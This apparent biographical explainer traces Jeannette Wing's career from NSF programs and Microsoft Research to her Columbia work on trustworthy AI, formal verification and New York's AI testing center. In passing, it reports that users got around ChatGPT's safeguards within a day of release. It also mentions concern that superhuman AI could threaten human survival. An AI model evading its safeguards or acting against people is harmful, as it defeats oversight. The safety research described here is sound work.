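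Expeditions in Computing is more likely to have been Wing's own program. Columbia University calls it one of her initiatives, meant for "big, risky bets". NSF's *Expeditions in Computing* (2007) offered three awards a year, each worth up to $10 million over five years, and deliberately left the choice of topics open. The first deadline was November 5, 2007, four months after Wing took office, so NSF staff may have started work on the program before she arrived. In the first round, 75 teams submitted preliminary proposals and 20 of them submitted full ones.

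Such large awards left less money for ordinary grants. At the $120,000 average the NSF was aiming for, $30 million would have paid for 250 of them, and CISE was already turning down most of its applicants. Wing argued that the risk was worth taking because the NSF should support research whose benefits might be far in the future. "Say 'No' to incrementalism!" she told the advisory committee. In *Thinking About Computing* (Wing, 2007), her first column for the CRA's newsletter, she had named some of the questions she wanted the field to pursue, including what intelligence is and whether people can build complex systems simply.

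She also started smaller programs. One was the Cluster Exploratory, a $5 million partnership with Google and IBM for research on computing with very large amounts of data. She hoped it would become a blueprint for other partnerships between universities, companies and government.

Two programs that Wing inherited changed considerably under her. One was the Global Environment for Networking Innovations (GENI), a planned facility where researchers could try out new designs for the internet. The NSF had asked for $20 million for GENI in 2008, before construction began. Wing wanted researchers to decide what they needed to learn before the NSF chose equipment. In early 2008 a new council took over from GENI's scientific advisers, adding theorists, economists and other social scientists. It would first write a research agenda, then choose experiments and work out what infrastructure they required.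 Separating the agenda from the construction project also protected the agenda from changes the NSF was making to its rules for large facilities.

The other was Cyber Trust, a security program that Wing broadened into Trustworthy Computing. She defined "trustworthy" as reliable, secure, private and usable. The NSF's 2009 budget request included $10 million each for theoretical foundations, privacy and usability. The first two were close to her own research.

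She also simplified how researchers applied for money. Many didn't know what the other divisions of CISE funded, so Wing had all three divisions issue their main calls for proposals together, with the same deadlines for grants of the same size.

### Microsoft Research

Wing joined Microsoft in January 2013 as a vice president and head of Microsoft Research International, responsible for the laboratories in Beijing, Bangalore and Cambridge, England. Her counterpart for the American laboratories was Peter Lee, who had been both her successor and her predecessor at Carnegie Mellon. In July 2013 she became a corporate vice president, and MIT Technology Review then described her as overseeing four American laboratories as well as the three abroad.

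A month after she started, Wing told Knies that her two main duties were to get the company's 850 researchers to work together across laboratories and to connect them with the rest of Microsoft. She wanted their research to improve existing products, but she also thought work with no obvious link to a product might become the start of a new business, and she hoped for results that would matter to science and society. She thought that moving from a university to industry was a huge change, but that moving to Microsoft Research was not, because it shared academic values. While there, she launched a program modeled on Expeditions.

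In September 2014 Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory, giving its researchers one day's notice. The laboratory worked mainly on distributed computing, in which many machines cooperate on a task, and on related problems of privacy, security and theory. It had about 50 researchers, 15 of them in a strong theory group, according to Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014). The closure was part of a plan to cut 18,000 Microsoft jobs under its new chief executive, Satya Nadella.

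On October 14 a group of prominent academics protested in an open letter to Wing, Lee and their superior, Harry Shum. The letter had 28 signatories at first, and many more researchers added their support online, as CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR's Letter to the Academic Community* (2014) reported. The signatories objected especially to the timing, because universities had already done their hiring for the year and many of the lab's researchers would have no academic job to go to until September 2015. They asked Microsoft to pay for temporary positions at universities and to explain what it now wanted from industrial research. They also warned that they could no longer recommend the company to their students as highly as before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab*.

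Shum replied for Microsoft a week later in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*. He wrote that every part of the company had to share in the job cuts, and that the decisions within Microsoft Research had been complicated and painful. He promised to help the researchers who had lost their jobs, but gave no details. He said Microsoft Research still had more than 1,000 people and that its commitment to fundamental research had not changed. He didn't explain why the company had chosen this laboratory or closed it so suddenly.

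Welsh (2014), in *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*, disagreed with the protest. He found the letter haughty, thought it underestimated the researchers' prospects in industry, and worried that it would put young computer scientists off industrial careers. One of the laboratory's former researchers was more cautious in Windows on Theory's *Out the Window* (2014), regretting having taken some of the management's statements at face value. The researcher advised people in industry to keep publishing or doing other work that outsiders can see, so that they are ready for their next job search.

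Wing's documented part in this is small. The academics wrote to her and two other executives, but Shum answered for the company and did not mention her. It isn't clear that the laboratory reported to her. According to MIT Technology Review, she oversaw four American laboratories in 2013, but Microsoft still had five in the United States after closing this one, according to CRA, so Silicon Valley may not have been among her four.

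## What has she done at Columbia, and how did she come to work on AI?

### The Data Science Institute

Wing left Microsoft in 2017 to become the first Avanessians Director of Columbia's Data Science Institute. In an interview with Martineau (2021), *Meet the Computer Scientist Overseeing Columbia’s $1 Billion Research Portfolio*, she said the goal of data science is to understand the world through data. The work runs from collecting data to telling a story about the results, and AI overlaps with data science by providing new techniques for analysis.

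She already knew something about AI from Microsoft. As the company gave AI a larger role, she helped its senior executives create a new division for AI and research, according to Columbia University's *Biographical Sketch*. The same biography states that she led the Silicon Valley laboratory during her first year at the company, so someone else had probably taken it over before Microsoft closed it in September 2014.

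Her slogan at Columbia was "Data for Good". The institute's mission was to advance data science, bring it into every discipline and profession, and ensure that people use data responsibly and for the benefit of society. In Columbia University's *Jeannette Wing Appointed Executive Vice President for Research*, the university's president, Lee Bollinger, listed as examples of the institute's work research on personalized medicine, wireless technology and the effects of climate change, and large studies of COVID-19 treatments. The institute also gave researchers more access to real-world datasets and worked with city agencies and community organizations.

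Much of this work would have been worthwhile data science whatever the slogan. The concern with responsible use is easier to see in the institute's task force on racial equity and in the Trustworthy AI initiative, which Wing created to study the unintended consequences of machine learning.

Under Wing, the institute collaborated with 17 of Columbia's schools, colleges and institutes and grew to more than 360 affiliated faculty members, though a professor can become an affiliate without doing anything very different. Wing told Martineau she was proudest of "creating bridges" between disciplines.

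She also organized the first Data Science Leadership Summit for universities, with money from the NSF and the Moore and Sloan foundations. Many universities were setting up data science programs at the time, and their directors had few models to copy. The summit led to the Academic Data Science Alliance, a network where these programs share what they have learned.

Wing was also a member of New York City's task force on automated decision systems, the software that city agencies use to make or support decisions about residents. In its November 2019 report, the task force recommended that the city involve the public more, formalize how agencies manage and report on their systems, and create a central body to guide those agencies. Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer that month but appointed no new regulator. The task force did not assess any individual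 system. Some members complained that the city had not told them which systems its agencies were using, and without that information they could hardly have judged whether the systems were fair.

### "Trustworthy AI"

Wing had spent her research career on programs that people write. In machine learning, she told Martineau, the computer writes the program itself by learning it from data, and people can't easily read the result. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) discusses how formal methods might handle such programs.

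The paper followed a symposium at the institute that brought together researchers in formal methods, security, privacy, fairness and machine learning. The preprint gives the symposium's date as fall 2020, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 2019, because the preprint itself is dated February 14, 2020.

Since her time at the NSF, Wing's list of what makes computing trustworthy had grown to include safety and availability. For AI she added accuracy on new data, robustness to changes in the input, fairness, accountability, transparency, explanations that people can understand, and the ethical collection and use of data. As examples of systems falling short, she noted that graffiti on a stop sign can make a classifier miss the sign, and that noise added to a picture of a harmless skin lesion can make a classifier call it malignant.

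Traditional formal verification has a compact notation:

M ⊨ P

M is the program or a mathematical model of it, P is the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". M might be a program whose processes use locks to take turns with shared data, and P might be that these processes never get stuck waiting for one another's locks, which is called deadlock. The proof often depends on assumptions about what surrounds the program. Code that controls a printer, for example, relies on the operating system to behave in certain ways. Researchers state those assumptions as an environment, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P.

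For a machine-learned model, Wing proposed stating assumptions about data instead:

D, M ⊨ P

D covers the data that developers have for training and testing, and the data that the model will be given later. The later data is the difficult part because nobody has seen it yet.

Wing mentioned a recruiting tool that decides whom to interview, and asked how to specify the future applicants for whom it should be fair. She didn't work the example out, but suppose the tool is a very simple classifier, M, that selects every applicant with at least five years' experience. To verify that M is fair, we have to specify both P and D.

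P might require the proportions of women and men whom M selects to differ by no more than five percentage points. Suppose that 40 percent of the women and 42 percent of the men in the available data have five years' experience. The gap is two points, so M satisfies P on this data, but it might not for next year's applicants.

For D, we might assume that each of these percentages will stay within 1.5 points of its present value. The largest possible gap is then exactly five points, between 43.5 percent of men and 38.5 percent of women. This proves D, M ⊨ P for every group of applicants that fits the assumption.

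The proof no longer applies if the assumption fails. For example, the company might start advertising to recent graduates of women's colleges, so that only 25 percent of its female applicants have five years' experience. If the figure for men is still 42 percent, the gap is 17 points, even though neither M nor the definition of fairness has changed.

Wing thought it was a mistake to try to prove P for all possible distributions of applicants, as one would prove a property of an ordinary program for all its inputs. Her reason was that a model is only meant to work for distributions that arise in the real world. In the hiring example, if M selects some applicants and rejects others, there must be a woman and a man whom it treats differently. If all the female applicants were exactly like her and all the male ones exactly like him, M would select everyone of one sex and no one of the other.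 The only classifiers that are fair for all distributions are therefore those that interview everybody or nobody, which would be useless to an employer.

But D can't be too narrow either, or the proof will cover few of the situations in which the company uses M. Wing also saw a risk of circular reasoning. If developers describe future data using the same assumptions they used to build the model, a proof won't reveal errors in those assumptions. She suggested checking D separately with statistical tools. In the hiring example, the company could compare each month's applicants with the assumed percentages. Another possibility was to start with a specification small enough for a person to inspect, then refine it.

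Choosing P also requires judgment. The rule of five years' experience treats applicants with the same experience alike, which is one idea of fairness, while another is equal selection rates. When only 25 percent of the women have enough experience, the company can't equalize the rates without giving up the common threshold or changing the rule for everyone. As Wing noted, some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible, and developers may also have to accept a less accurate model to get a fairer one.

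When an ordinary program fails verification, the verifier may produce a counterexample, such as an input that leads to a wrong answer, which the programmer can use to find the mistake. Wing asked what the equivalent would be for a machine-learned model. For instance, one rejected woman doesn't show that selection rates are unequal, because those rates describe a whole group of applicants. Even when a group does provide a counterexample, it may not be clear whether to change the model, collect more data or change the property being verified.

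For image recognition, D has to specify which changes to a picture the model should tolerate. Researchers often allow any sufficiently small change to the pixels, but Wing was more interested in meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening the image. The right choice depends on the task. A system that looks for cars on the road should still recognize a car with a dented door, but a quality-control system at a car factory should detect the dent.

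She also asked which properties of an AI system's parts carry over to the whole. She and Herlihy had proved 30 years earlier that linearizability carries over for objects that processes share. Nobody had a comparable result for, say, the fairness or robustness of a system with several learned components.

Wing's account of neural networks is partly inaccurate. She described the labels on their connections as probabilities, but they are usually weights, which can be negative or greater than one. A trained network can also give the same output every time for the same input. This doesn't weaken her main argument, because the inputs come from an uncertain world and a property such as equal selection rates still depends on their distribution.

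Wing herself stated a more serious limit. Verification can deal only with what people can formalize, and she thought some properties on her list, such as transparency and ethics, might never be formalizable. Even a complete proof would therefore not cover everything she meant by "trustworthy". The paper set out a research agenda, without new theorems or experiments, and presented formal methods as one approach among many. A year and a half later, she told Martineau that it was hard even to define the properties formally, "let alone prove" that an AI system had any of them.

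### "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

Wing and 16 others co-wrote a more ambitious paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees of safety, and cites Wing's work as a central example of the approach. A world model would describe mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, in a form that others can check.

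The world model serves much the same purpose as D and E in Wing's notation, but it has to cover far more, in principle every future effect of the system that matters for safety. This is the approach's weakest point, because a proof can't rule out harm through a route the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted the model to err on the side of caution, and they acknowledged that "harm" is hard to define formally.

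They considered harms beyond those in Wing's 2020 paper, which covered areas such as medical diagnosis, court decisions and hiring. They also discussed the concern that AI systems more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. The paper has so many authors that it is only weak evidence of how likely Wing thinks this is.

Some AI companies have since adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These can include proofs. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) objected that much of this work assesses only whether a finished AI system is safe to release. They noted that in aerospace, the argument for safety rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and engineers keep revising it until the system is retired. They were not writing about guaranteed safe AI, but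 a proof made only once, at release, would be open to a similar objection, since the world it describes will keep changing.

### Executive Vice President for Research

Wing became Columbia's Executive Vice President for Research on September 1, 2021. She was the first woman, the first Asian American and the first computer science professor in the post. The university had spent $1 billion on research the previous year. She oversees this research, but much of a university's research money comes from outside sponsors for particular projects, so she does not choose how to spend all of it. Her office helps researchers from different schools work together and makes sure they follow legal and ethical rules. It also covers the medical center, the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory and the Nevis Laboratories, according to Columbia University's *Jeannette Wing, PhD (RCEC Chair)*.

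Bollinger announced that Wing would promote fundamental research with practical applications in eight areas, including AI, quantum science, biotechnology and energy. She would also build more partnerships outside the university and bring more people from underrepresented groups into research. Wing told Martineau she took the job because Congress was considering about $200 billion for science and technology research, and "just a sliver" of it could take Columbia in new directions. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act the following year but later provided much less for research than the act had authorized.

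In March 2025 the Trump administration canceled about $400 million in federal grants and contracts with Columbia, accusing the university of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment. Many of these awards covered several years, so the figure can't be compared directly with annual spending. In May Columbia laid off nearly 180 people whose work the grants had supported and set up a fund to help researchers keep projects going while they looked for other money. In July the university agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims of discrimination against Jewish employees. The government agreed to restore most of the canceled grants.

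Wing was also concerned about computing power. She told Martineau that companies such as Google and Amazon had clusters of processors that universities could never afford, and she hoped to get access by collaborating with industry. New York State offered a different solution with Empire AI, a computing center that the state's universities share. Its first phase began in the fall of 2024 at the University at Buffalo, with Columbia as one of seven founding members. Funding came to more than $400 million, including $250 million in state capital money and over $125 million from the founding institutions and private partners, according to *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2024).

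Wing joined Empire AI's board of directors. At the launch, she described interest from Columbia researchers who wanted to develop new AI techniques, and from others who would use AI to understand the brain, model the earth or fight misinformation.

### The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research

Empire AI also connects Wing with NYCAIRR, the center she now helps lead. Tom Secunda, who chairs Empire AI's board, co-founded the financial information company Bloomberg and graduated from Binghamton University. In January 2026 he led a group of donors who gave Binghamton $30 million to establish the center, and the State University of New York added $25 million in capital funding, as the Office of Governor Hochul announced in *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The center will use Empire AI's computers, according to News 12's *New York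 launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026), so it does not have to spend its $55 million on building a comparable facility.

In January, the state presented the center mainly as a place for research on the safety, security and transparency of AI. When Governor Hochul formally launched it on November 10, testing had become more prominent. The center's mandate is to test the most advanced AI systems independently, carry out scientific research and train experts in AI safety, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). Researchers will study how the systems work and whether they behave as intended. They will also examine whether people can manipulate the systems and whether these can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility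 and Research* (2026).

Wing spent most of her research career developing ways to prove that systems behave correctly, rather than ways to test them. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that tests alone can't provide strong safety guarantees. They noted that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. But no one can yet prove much about systems of that size, and Wing's 2020 paper had already treated testing and statistical checks as useful complements to proof.

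The center brings together more than 80 researchers from across the state. Binghamton had planned a national search for the center's leaders, and Wing's appointment is interim. Her co-director is Greg Morrisett, who was dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York City, when Empire AI began. He was one of her doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon.

Speaking about the appointment in November, Wing emphasized the need to protect individuals and society from AI's potential risks so that the technology "will do no harm", Keswani reported. In 2020 she had defined safety in almost the same words, as whether a computing system does no harm.
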